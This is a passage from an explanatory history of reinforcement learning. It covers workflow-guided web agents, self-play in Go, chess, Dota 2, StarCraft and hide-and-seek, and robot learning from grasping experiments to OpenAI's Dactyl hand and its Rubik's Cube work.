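In the earlier World of Bits experiments, training agents to imitate demonstrations before reinforcement learning often failed to improve on reinforcement learning alone, as Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) note in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. Demonstrations can help by showing an agent what success looks like, but a few of them cover only a small share of the pages it might see, and agents copied the wrong things. In a task with many checkboxes, for example, they tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because every demonstration included that click while the choice of boxes varied.

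Liu and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to limit what the agent tried. Their program could derive a workflow from a demonstration of someone forwarding an email: click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box and click "Send". The workflow didn't specify which email or which address, so the agent still had to explore. But if the workflow reduced the choices for each of three clicks from 100 to 5, a random attempt would succeed one time in 125 instead of one in a million. The program tried many workflows and learned which ones led to reward. It then trained a neural network on the successful attempts.

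This method outperformed the system of Shi and colleagues on all but two of the 40 MiniWoB tasks that Liu and colleagues tested. It used at most 10 demonstrations per task, compared with about 200 for the earlier system. On some additional tasks, Liu and colleagues compared it with imitation followed by reinforcement learning, using the same neural network for both:

| Task | Steps needed at most | Imitation, then RL (% success) | Workflow method (% success) |
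|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Select 5 to 12 named checkboxes | 13 | 0 | 84 |
| Select checkboxes described by synonyms | 7 | 51 | 94 |
| Handle an email, with the goal given as a filled-in form | 4 | 43 | 99 |
| Handle an email, with the goal given in ordinary language | 4 | 28 | 93 |
| Act on every matching tweet | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Better exploration made a large difference, though it did not solve every long task. Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier. Their network read the page's underlying code, whereas the earlier system relied mainly on pixels. It chose among the elements on the page rather than all points on the screen, and it could type only text taken from the goal. They left out half of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks because these required other actions. Their agent was much better at simple web pages, but it depended on the kind of special access that Universe was designed to avoid.

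### Why Karpathy thinks it was too early

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy called the field's focus on games "a misstep" that OpenAI had shared. He said he had always doubted that games would lead to general AI, because he wanted something more like an accountant that works in the real digital world. The 2016 news story supports his memory, reporting that he was already questioning how useful games would be.

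But Karpathy also thinks that his own web project came "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds reward too rarely to learn, however much computing power it uses. In his view, the agents lacked a neural network that already had good internal representations of what it saw. Today's computer-using agents get these representations from a large language model, which researchers train first.

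In the three-click example, an agent that already knows what "forward this to Alice" means has good reason to try the "Forward" button before the other 99 cells. If such knowledge gave it a 50% chance of making each click correctly, it would succeed in one attempt out of eight, which would give reinforcement learning plenty of successes to learn from. Liu and colleagues had got a similar benefit from demonstrations, but they needed new ones for each kind of task.

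Patel objected that animals learn from raw experience without first learning language, so an AI system might do the same. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch, because evolution has built a great deal into their brains. A zebra, for example, can run within minutes of birth. He regards pre-training on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution that gives reinforcement learning the starting point it needs. The lack of such a starting point explains why the agents of 2016 struggled, but it doesn't show that text is the only one that would work.

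Schulman is kinder to Universe, which he considers the right idea, perhaps a decade too early. OpenAI's *Computer using agent* gives that view some support. It describes a later OpenAI agent, built on a language model, that also reads pixels from the screen and uses a virtual mouse and keyboard.

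## Self-play and multi-agent training, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI's web agents rarely earned a reward because they started out clicking at random, which seldom completed even simple tasks. In competitive games, self-play avoids this problem. An agent playing against a copy of itself wins about half its games, however badly it plays, so it always has both successes and failures to learn from. Self-play had already helped AlphaGo, and from 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI relied on it much more heavily. Sutskever saw it as a path to general AI.

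### How self-play works

In self-play, a neural network starts with random weights and plays many games against itself. The rules determine who won and, as with AlphaGo, training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The slightly better network then plays itself again, so its opponent has improved by the same amount.

A copy of itself is a useful opponent for a learning agent because the two are evenly matched. In 100 games, each side wins about 50, and this remains true as both improve, so nobody has to design a series of harder and harder exercises. A beginner playing an expert who wins 999 games out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of losing 100 games in a row, and identical results don't show which of its moves were better than others. An opponent that always loses is no more useful, for the same reason.

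Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without either side improving. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock teaches its opponent to play paper, which leads to scissors and then to rock again. Researchers therefore usually include some games against older versions of the agent, so that a new strategy also has to beat the strategies it replaced.

### Sutskever's case for self-play

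On June 12, 2017, Sutskever described self-play to Musk as "a key path to AGI" in an email that OpenAI later published. He argued that a game's rules can be simple while its best strategy is immensely complex, so self-play produces "something out of nothing". He compared the agents to children, who find each other's company challenging, and thought the same would be true of a group of superintelligences. He reasoned that because their opponents would always keep up, the agents would have to become more and more intelligent, "without bound".

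OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) argued that a supervised system can only be as good as its training data, whereas in self-play the data improve as the agent does.

A month later, Sutskever told Musk that several key ideas were still missing, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. But he expected that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use enough computing power to have a real chance of producing general AI, given the right algorithm. He thought researchers would find that algorithm after two to four more years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation", which meant between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest.

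Competition makes a game harder as the players improve. But Sutskever's argument also requires that getting better at the game makes an agent more generally intelligent, which is much less obvious.

### Go, chess and shogi without human games

AlphaGo had started by imitating human players. In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that data from human experts is often expensive and may limit how good a system can become.

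AlphaGo Zero has a single network that looks at the board and produces two outputs. One is a probability p(a) for each move a, and the other is an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations with a tree search much like AlphaGo's. The search gives its own probability π(a) to each move, based on how often it tried that move. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually a better guide than p. When the game ends, the program also knows the result z, which is +1 or −1. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

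(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the network's weights θ small, which makes it less likely to memorize particular games.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 20%, but the search looks ahead and spends 70% of its tries on A. Training then raises the network's probability for A. The next search explores A sooner and can explore what follows it in more depth, which produces better targets for the next round of training. The search thus supplies the training targets that human players' moves had supplied for AlphaGo.

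After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while the older version had used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

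Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict human moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after less than 24 hours of training. This supported the claim that imitation can hold a system back, at least in Go.

AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on its search. The larger network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 with the search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The search requires the exact position that each move leads to. The rules of Go supplied this, so they served as a perfect simulator as well as the source of the reward.

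In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. The new program, AlphaZero, allowed for draws and no longer used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected. It played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

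| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialized chips generated the games. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was evidently much better at choosing which positions to examine.

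*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so what AlphaZero learned in chess did not help it with shogi. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

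### Dota 2, one against one

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board. OpenAI wanted a game closer to the real world in this respect, and chose the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with special abilities, and the team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, so an agent that acts every fourth frame makes roughly 20,000 decisions.

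Many researchers thought existing methods could not handle this. Irpan (2017) wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that playing Dota 2 or the strategy game StarCraft competently would require new ideas.

OpenAI started with a simpler version of Dota 2 in which one hero fights another. An engineer spent about three months writing a program by hand to play this version, according to Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), an interview with two members of the team. A program trained by reinforcement learning and self-play beat the handwritten one after a week or two of work. In August 2017, OpenAI took its bot to The International, the game's world championship. The bot beat several leading professionals in private and then beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage.

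OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) said that the bot had learned from scratch by self-play, without imitation, but one part of its play seems to have been an exception. At the start of a game, players often block their own computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down. In an interview with Y Combinator, Brockman said he had trained a network to copy this maneuver from human games. The network sometimes zigzagged even when there were no soldiers to block. A colleague then used reinforcement learning to make it effective.

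The matches also showed that the bot could misjudge situations it had not met in self-play. One professional, Pajkatt, won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand because its copies never bought one. OpenAI added the purchase to the options used in training. Two days later the bot had learned to lure its opponent into attacking, though it seemed broken because it kept losing health in the opening minutes. After a few more hours of self-play, it learned not to fall for the trick and stopped using it.

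OpenAI then let visitors to the tournament play more than 1,000 games against the bot, and the visitors found three reliable ways to beat it. One was to lead a growing crowd of enemy soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. Self-play had prepared the bot for opponents that played like itself, but not for people who played differently.

### OpenAI Five

In June 2018, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had begun to beat amateur teams at the video game Dota 2. Each network received about 20,000 numbers describing what a human player could find out, such as the positions and health of the heroes, instead of the picture on the screen. Producing and processing the pictures would have required thousands of graphics processors.

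OpenAI trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method its researchers had introduced the year before. The network gives a probability to each action and also estimates how much reward will follow. After some play, training calculates each action's advantage A, which is how much better things went than the network had estimated. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, but PPO limits the size of the change. With a typical limit of 20%, it maximizes the average of

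min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function replaces any value below 0.8 with 0.8 and any value above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a hero had a 10% chance of attacking, attacked, and did better than expected. Raising that chance to 12% increases the result of the formula, but raising it further does not. The limit is useful because the recorded games show how well the old policy worked and are a poor guide to a very different one. The agent then plays new games with the updated policy.

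If OpenAI had rewarded only winning, the reward would have come after 20,000 decisions. It therefore also rewarded signs of progress that human players watch, such as wealth and kills, and subtracted the other team's average reward. When OpenAI trained the one-on-one bot only on wins and losses, the bot learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving at the level of a good semi-professional. OpenAI also increased the discount factor γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which raised the delay at which a reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes.

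OpenAI used a setting called "team spirit" to train teamwork. At 0, each hero received only its own reward, and at 1 it received only the team's average. OpenAI gradually raised the setting from 0 to 1, so the heroes first learned to earn their own rewards.

OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota every day on 128,000 processor cores, with 256 graphics processors for training. It played 80% of its games against the latest version of itself and the rest against older versions.

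### Two losses and a win

OpenAI Five at first played a restricted version of the game. Both teams had to use the same five heroes, and players could not become invisible or place items that reveal hidden parts of the map. Each hero also had its own indestructible courier to deliver supplies, whereas a team normally shares one that opponents can kill. Inverse objected that OpenAI could compete with good teams only because it had simplified the rules. In July 2018, OpenAI lifted several restrictions, let the teams choose from 18 heroes, and raised the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds.

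On August 5, OpenAI Five played a team ranked in the top 0.05% of Dota 2 players. OpenAI (2018) reported that the system won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For the third, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the system, which estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% and lost. It also had trouble with some unusual situations. According to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, one hero stood still when a player's spell blocked its path.

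Later that month, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, to the professional team paiN Gaming in 51 minutes and to a group of Chinese stars in 45. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* describes how both teams trapped the bots in places they had not learned to leave. The system had trained for only six days with a single shared courier, but OpenAI did not think this explained the losses and planned more training and bug fixes.

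On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in San Francisco. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since August 2018 mainly to eight times as much training computation. The system had played about 45,000 years of Dota, up from 10,000. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, which was at a disadvantage because it had trained under earlier rules.

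The match still used a limited version of the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the teams could choose from 17 of the 117 heroes, and that the system's heroes bought items according to hand-written rules. OpenAI had tried training with 25 heroes, but by the time of the match the system had reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the added heroes.

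For four days after the win, OpenAI let anyone play against the system online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. That total includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, which counted as wins for the system. Without them, the rate is 99.0%. The system did much better against the public than the one-on-one bot had. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind worked on StarCraft II at the same time. Players of this game gather resources, build a base and command an army while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned by imitating human games, because agents trained without them did not find good strategies. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it also used statistics from human games to guide decisions such as what to build and in what order.

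AlphaStar then trained in a league, where some agents trained to beat particular groups of other agents and so searched for weaknesses that ordinary self-play might have missed. This addressed the problem that Pajkatt had exposed in Dota. Berner and colleagues contrast the league with the training of OpenAI Five, which played only against versions of itself. By early 2019, AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private but lost its live match. In October, DeepMind reported that it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

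AlphaStar weakens the claim that self-play produces "something out of nothing". In Go, agents could learn by starting from random play and using search, but StarCraft offers so many possible strategies that DeepMind first trained its agents to imitate human players.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI also tested whether competition would teach agents skills they were not directly rewarded for. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three "hiders" played against as many "seekers" in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The only other reward was a penalty for leaving the play area. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of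 each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

The agents trained with PPO and self-play, and went through six stages:

| Games played, approximately | New strategy |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Seekers chase hiders, who run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps far away and lock them |
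| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defense to be the last stage. But the seekers found an advantage in riding boxes, which they could do only because the simulator, unlike the real world, let agents push themselves along without standing on the ground.

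This was good evidence for part of Sutskever's argument. Nobody had rewarded the agents for using tools, and each team's new strategy gave the other a new problem to solve. Baker and colleagues compared this to evolution, where competing species keep forcing each other to adapt. They found fewer stages of strategy when the simulated worlds varied less, so competition alone was not enough to produce them all.

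Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents could use what they had learned on other tasks in the same simulated world, such as remembering objects that were out of sight, finding the way, and building things. After 380 million games of hide-and-seek, the agents learned a number of these tasks faster, or ended up better at them, than agents that started from scratch, but the researchers called the differences "not drastic". They thought the agents' skills were too entangled with one another to adapt easily to a new task.

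### Inventing a language

Sutskever's June 2017 email also listed a project in which agents would develop a language because communicating helped them earn rewards. In one OpenAI experiment, by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, agents moved around a flat world with colored landmarks. One agent might have information that another had to go to the red landmark, but could communicate this only by sending symbols that had no meaning at the start. The agents shared a reward, so they all gained if they came to use the symbols in the same way.

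The agents came to use separate symbols for actions, landmarks and agents, and combined them into messages that amounted to "go to, red landmark, blue agent". When the researchers removed the symbols, the agents pointed or guided each other instead. The symbols had the grounding that Hassabis thought text lacked, because each one referred to something in the agents' world. But the agents needed words only for the few things in it. Sutskever told Musk that the agents were doing "stuff" but that it was "still work in progress".

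Agents in a richer simulated world would probably have needed more words, but those words would not have been English. In Go, a move is good if it wins, whatever people think of it, but the meaning of "dog" depends on how people use the word, which agents that only talk to each other cannot discover. To understand people, an agent would have to learn from them or from what they had written.

### Where the argument fell short

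Self-play needs a game whose rules determine who won. Go, Dota and hide-and-seek have such rules, but no rule determines which of two business letters is better or whether an agent has understood a question. Even in Dota, where the winner is clear, OpenAI designed extra rewards to speed up learning.

Self-play also pushes an agent to improve only at what helps it win. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work in any two-team contest that a laboratory could simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. That class of problems is large, but it excludes most of what people do at work. After the match against OG, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in a comment quoted by Packt, hesitated to conclude much about general AI because a bounded game that a system can play for 45,000 years is very different from acting in the world.

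Skills transferred better within a game than between games. OpenAI Five kept most of its ability through repeated changes to Dota's rules, and it could play alongside human teammates although it had trained only with copies of itself. But its inputs and outputs described Dota's heroes, items and map, so the network could not take a StarCraft position or a sentence as input. Sutskever had listed the ability to use one skill to learn another among the ideas still missing in 2017, and training through competition did not produce it.

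### Known algorithms at a larger scale

Dota changed researchers' minds about how much they could do without new algorithms. OpenAI had picked the game because it seemed too hard for existing ones. The team expected to need new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals for another. Instead, a larger version of PPO, an existing algorithm, learned to plan over several minutes, "contrary to our own expectations", as OpenAI wrote in June 2018.

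The work was mostly engineering. Szymon Sidor, a member of the team, told Y Combinator that what people think of as machine learning science had taken perhaps a few person-weeks on the one-on-one bot. Much of the effort went into keeping thousands of machines supplied with fresh games. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, as could training on data only a few minutes out of date. Training on eight times as much data at each step made early learning about 2.5 times as fast.

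The result depended on the system's design as well as its scale. OpenAI changed the system more than twenty times during the ten months of training, each time carrying over what the network had learned. After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a new network from scratch with the final design. Training it took about 20% of the original computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Much of the original computation had therefore gone into training with designs that the team later improved.

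The remaining problem was the amount of experience that training required. The Dota system had played the equivalent of 45,000 years, far longer than any physical machine could practice. OpenAI named learning from less experience as a next challenge for reinforcement learning. It had also partly avoided the problem by using the same training system to teach a robotic hand in simulation.

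## Robot learning, 2015 to 2021

Robots need many attempts to learn by trial and error, but a physical robot can only practice in real time and wears out. Google ran many robots at once and pooled their attempts. OpenAI trained a policy in simulation and then ran it on a physical robot, a method called sim-to-real transfer.

### Why laboratories wanted robots

Hassabis had argued that a machine needs to act in the world to understand it, and a robot does so more directly than a program that plays Atari games. Physical tasks are also hard to fake. A reading system could do well on SQuAD by finding a phrase near the right words, but a robot that drops a cup has failed regardless of how it chose its grip. OpenAI had made housework one of its goals in 2016, and it would be a good test of generality because every home is different.

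OpenAI eventually worked on a humanlike robot hand. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), engineers had spent 60 years designing a new robot for each hard task, while people do all of them with the same two hands. In *Learning Dexterity*, Paino, Petron and colleagues (2019) called the human hand a "universal end-effector", a tool at the end of an arm that suits any job. OpenAI expected humanlike dexterity in a robot to lead to general-purpose robots.

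### Hundreds of thousands of grasps

Picking up an unfamiliar object is a basic skill for a household robot, and a robot can check for itself whether it has succeeded. *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), by Pinto and Gupta, used 50,000 grasping attempts from 700 hours of robot time, whereas most earlier work had used a few hundred examples. Their robot picked up new objects 66% of the time.

Google ran a much larger experiment, described in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), in which 6 to 14 robot arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. Krizhevsky of the AlexNet team was a co-author. The network receives a camera image and a proposed gripper movement, and estimates the probability that the gripper will pick something up if it makes that movement and closes. To choose a movement, the program uses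 the network to score 64 random ones, keeps the best six, and generates 64 more that resemble them. After three such rounds, the arm starts to move. The program repeats this process two to five times per second, so it can react if an object rolls away.

The robots checked for themselves whether each grasp had succeeded, so nobody had to label the attempts. If the fingers had not closed completely, the robot was probably holding something. To detect thin objects, it dropped whatever it held and compared pictures of the bin from before and after the drop. Random movements succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, so unlike OpenAI's web agents, the robots had successes to learn from at the start.

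Levine and colleagues also tested their system without returning objects to the bin, so that the robot could not keep picking the easy ones. The system failed in 17.5% of the first 30 attempts, compared with 50.8% for a hand-designed system. A version trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed 47.5% of the time, and one trained on the first half failed 25.0%. The later data also contained more successful grasps, so the amount of data may not explain all of the improvement. The robots had practiced only on flat surfaces, and the researchers did not expect the system to work well on shelves or with a very different robot.

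*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) treated grasping as a full reinforcement learning problem. It used Q-learning, as DQN had, but an arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the network could not have a separate output for each movement as DQN does for each joystick move. Instead, QT-Opt's network takes a movement as an input and returns its value, and the program searches for a good movement by sampling, much as the 2016 system did. The reward was 1 if the robot had lifted an object by the end of the attempt and 0 if it had not, with a penalty of 0.05 for each earlier step to encourage speed.

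Seven robots collected 580,000 grasps over four months, and another 28,000 during the final training. QT-Opt then grasped objects it had not trained with in 96% of attempts, compared with 78% for the 2016 method. Because the reward depended on how the whole attempt ended, the robots learned to prepare their grasps, for example by pushing blocks apart or knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. But its lead was much smaller when a robot had to empty a bin of 28 objects. Over 30 attempts, QT-Opt succeeded 76% of the time and the older method 72%, partly because the last objects were small and often stuck in a corner.

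Kalashnikov and colleagues thought robots could learn other skills with the method. But each skill would need its own automatic test of success, and probably much more practice. Checking whether a gripper holds something is much easier than checking whether a shirt is properly folded.

### Making simulations useful

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once without any of them breaking, but it never models friction, wear or the bending of soft materials exactly. A policy can come to depend on these errors and then fail on a real robot. Researchers call the difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap.

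Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, made their simulator more varied rather than more accurate. They trained a network to find an object on a table from a single camera picture. For each training picture, their program placed the object at random, added up to ten others, gave every surface a random color or pattern, changed the lights, and moved the camera by a few centimeters. Because the program set the object's position, each picture came with a correct label. The pictures did not look realistic, but they varied so much that the network could not rely on any particular color or shadow. A network trained this way may handle a real photograph as it would another simulated variation.

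Tobin and colleagues tested the network on 480 photographs of simple shapes, without training it on any photographs of the table. Its estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick up objects from a cluttered table.

OpenAI also worked on sparse rewards, which are as much of a problem for robots as for game-playing agents. Researchers can add rewards for partial progress, but *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) warns that these are hard to design and may lead a robot to a worse solution. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues instead found a way to learn from failed attempts. They compare this to a hockey player learning from a shot that missed to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further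 to the right.

Suppose a robot has to push a box to a mark 30 cm away. It gets a reward of 0 if the box is on the mark after a push and −1 if it isn't. After three pushes, the box has reached only 20 cm:

| Push | Position of the box afterwards | Reward if the goal is 30 cm | Reward if the goal is 20 cm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 15 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 20 cm | −1 | 0 |

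With the original goal, every reward is −1, so the rewards don't show which pushes were useful. Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt a second time as if the goal had been 20 cm, so the third push counts as a success. Changing the goal afterward is valid because the goal affects which push the robot chooses but not where that push sends the box. The network receives the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching 20 cm can help it reach 25 cm and later 30 cm.

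Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle in which a program must turn one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. DQN solved it for strings of up to 13 digits, and DQN with hindsight replay solved it for strings of up to 50. They also used the method to train a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The policies worked on a physical arm.

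Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the practice attempts at the lifting task with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) tested hindsight replay alone, without this help, and it always failed. Another solution, which Andrychowicz and colleagues found, was to put some of the goals on the table. Hindsight replay also requires a goal that a program can determine from the outcome, such as the position of a box. Identifying which goal a failed attempt at tidying a kitchen had achieved would be much harder.

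### Dactyl

In July 2018, OpenAI presented Dactyl, a system that turns a block to a chosen orientation in the palm of a robotic hand. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few researchers had managed to control such a hand well. It can move in 24 independent ways, compared with seven for a typical robot arm.

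Dactyl did not use hindsight replay. OpenAI trained it with PPO, using the same code as for OpenAI Five, and rewarded every bit of progress:

r = d_before − d_after

Here d is the angle between the block's orientation and the target orientation. If a movement reduced the angle from 1.0 to 0.9 radians, the reward was 0.1. The hand also received 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block.

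OpenAI extended domain randomization from the scene's appearance to its physics. For each simulated attempt, the program set the masses of the block and the parts of the hand to between 50% and 150% of their normal values, and friction to between 70% and 130%. It also delayed some movements and nudged the block with small random forces. A grip that works on a light, rough block may fail on a heavy, slippery one, so the policy needed a memory to infer which kind the hand was holding. After five seconds of handling, researchers could tell from this memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

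This variety made training much slower. Dactyl needed about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about three for the same skill in a simulator without randomization. With 6,144 processor cores, the 100 years took 50 hours. OpenAI then ran ten trials of each version on the real hand and counted how many targets in a row it reached. A trial ended when the hand dropped the object, took more than 80 seconds to reach a target, or reached 50 targets:

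| Version | Median number of targets reached |
|---|---:|
| Block, with all randomizations | 13 |
| Block, without randomization | 0 |
| Block, with all randomizations but no memory | 3 |
| Block, located by ordinary cameras instead of motion tracking | 11.5 |
| Eight-sided prism | 5 |

Randomization clearly made the difference between failure and success, but the median in simulation was 50, so a large gap remained between simulation and the physical hand. The skill was also narrow. The policy for the prism needed further training with that shape, and the hand could turn a ball only a few times in a row, perhaps because OpenAI had not randomized how objects roll. Andrychowicz and colleagues said broken hardware was one of their main difficulties. They did not use the hand's touch sensors because these were too hard to simulate.

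MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself* (2018) called the dexterity of OpenAI's robot hand remarkable but said the hand was far too clumsy for a factory or warehouse. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), published the month after the company released GPT, described a cycle of developing a learning algorithm, scaling it up to solve hard simulated tasks, and applying the result to the real world. OpenAI called repeating this cycle at a larger scale "the primary route" by which it hoped to reach general AI.

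### The Rubik's Cube

In October 2019, OpenAI announced that the same type of hand had solved a Rubik's Cube. This is harder than turning a block because the hand has to rotate one face while holding the rest still, and a slightly misaligned face can jam the others. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* quoted Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, who called it "a really hard problem".

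Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, no longer chose the ranges of the random values by hand. Their method, automatic domain randomization, draws each physical property λ from a range:

λ ~ U(φ_low, φ_high)

U means that every value between the two limits is equally likely. At first, both limits equal the value measured on the real equipment, so there is only one simulated world. From time to time, the program sets one property to one of its limits and tests the policy there. It moves that limit outward by a fixed step if the policy does well enough, and inward if the policy does badly. The task gets harder as the policy improves, somewhat as in self-play. By the end, the simulated cubes were between 4.9 and 6.6 cm wide, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its normal strength.

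Akkaya and colleagues compared automatic and hand-chosen randomization ranges on Dactyl's block task. After about two weeks of training, the policy with automatic ranges reached a median of 11.5 targets on the real hand, compared with 1 for the policy with hand-chosen ranges. Longer training at a larger scale raised the median with automatic ranges to 42. They also reran the original 2018 policy, and its median had fallen from 13 to 2, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings.

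For the cube, OpenAI trained its policy for several months on 64 graphics processors and more than 29,000 processor cores, giving it about 13,000 years of simulated experience. To test it, the researchers gave the hand a solved cube and had it carry out a scramble, which takes the same kinds of movements as solving one. The full sequence required 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The hand completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. OpenAI reported these results as success rates of 60% for scrambles that take 15 face turns to undo and 20% for the hardest ones, which take 26. Almost every scramble takes fewer than 26. With only ten trials, the true rate for the hardest scrambles could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

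These rates also depended on a cube with sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, it completed half of the sequence in two trials and never completed all of it. Even the cube used in those trials had small pieces cut out of its center stickers so that the cameras could tell how far each face had turned.

The hand coped with some situations it had not been trained on. It could make several turns when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though they did not measure how much worse it did. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy got faster as it handled a cube, from roughly 5.6 seconds for the first flip to about 4 seconds later. OpenAI called this learning to learn and considered it important for general-purpose systems, but the policy was adapting to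 the size and friction of a particular cube and could not learn a different task this way.

### Who solved the cube?

OpenAI trained neural networks to locate a Rubik's Cube and control the fingers of a robot hand, while a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, calculated the sequence of moves. OpenAI announced that it had trained the networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube", and critics objected that the announcement suggested the system had learned to solve the puzzle itself.

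OpenAI had mentioned Kociemba's algorithm in the announcement and explained in a footnote that it used the algorithm so it could focus on perception and handling objects, which were still difficult for machines. Akkaya and colleagues likewise wrote that existing software could easily find the solution to a Rubik's Cube and that the real problem was sensing and control.

This is a good answer for a result about dexterity, since a learned solver would not have made the cube easier to hold, but it is less convincing for a result about general AI. A household robot has to decide what to do as well as how to move, whereas people had given this hand a perfect planner for the one task it could do.

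### The forecasts

In 2017, Sutskever had expected the robot work to go much faster. OpenAI later published two of the emails in which Sutskever made forecasts to Musk, and a third is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*:

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
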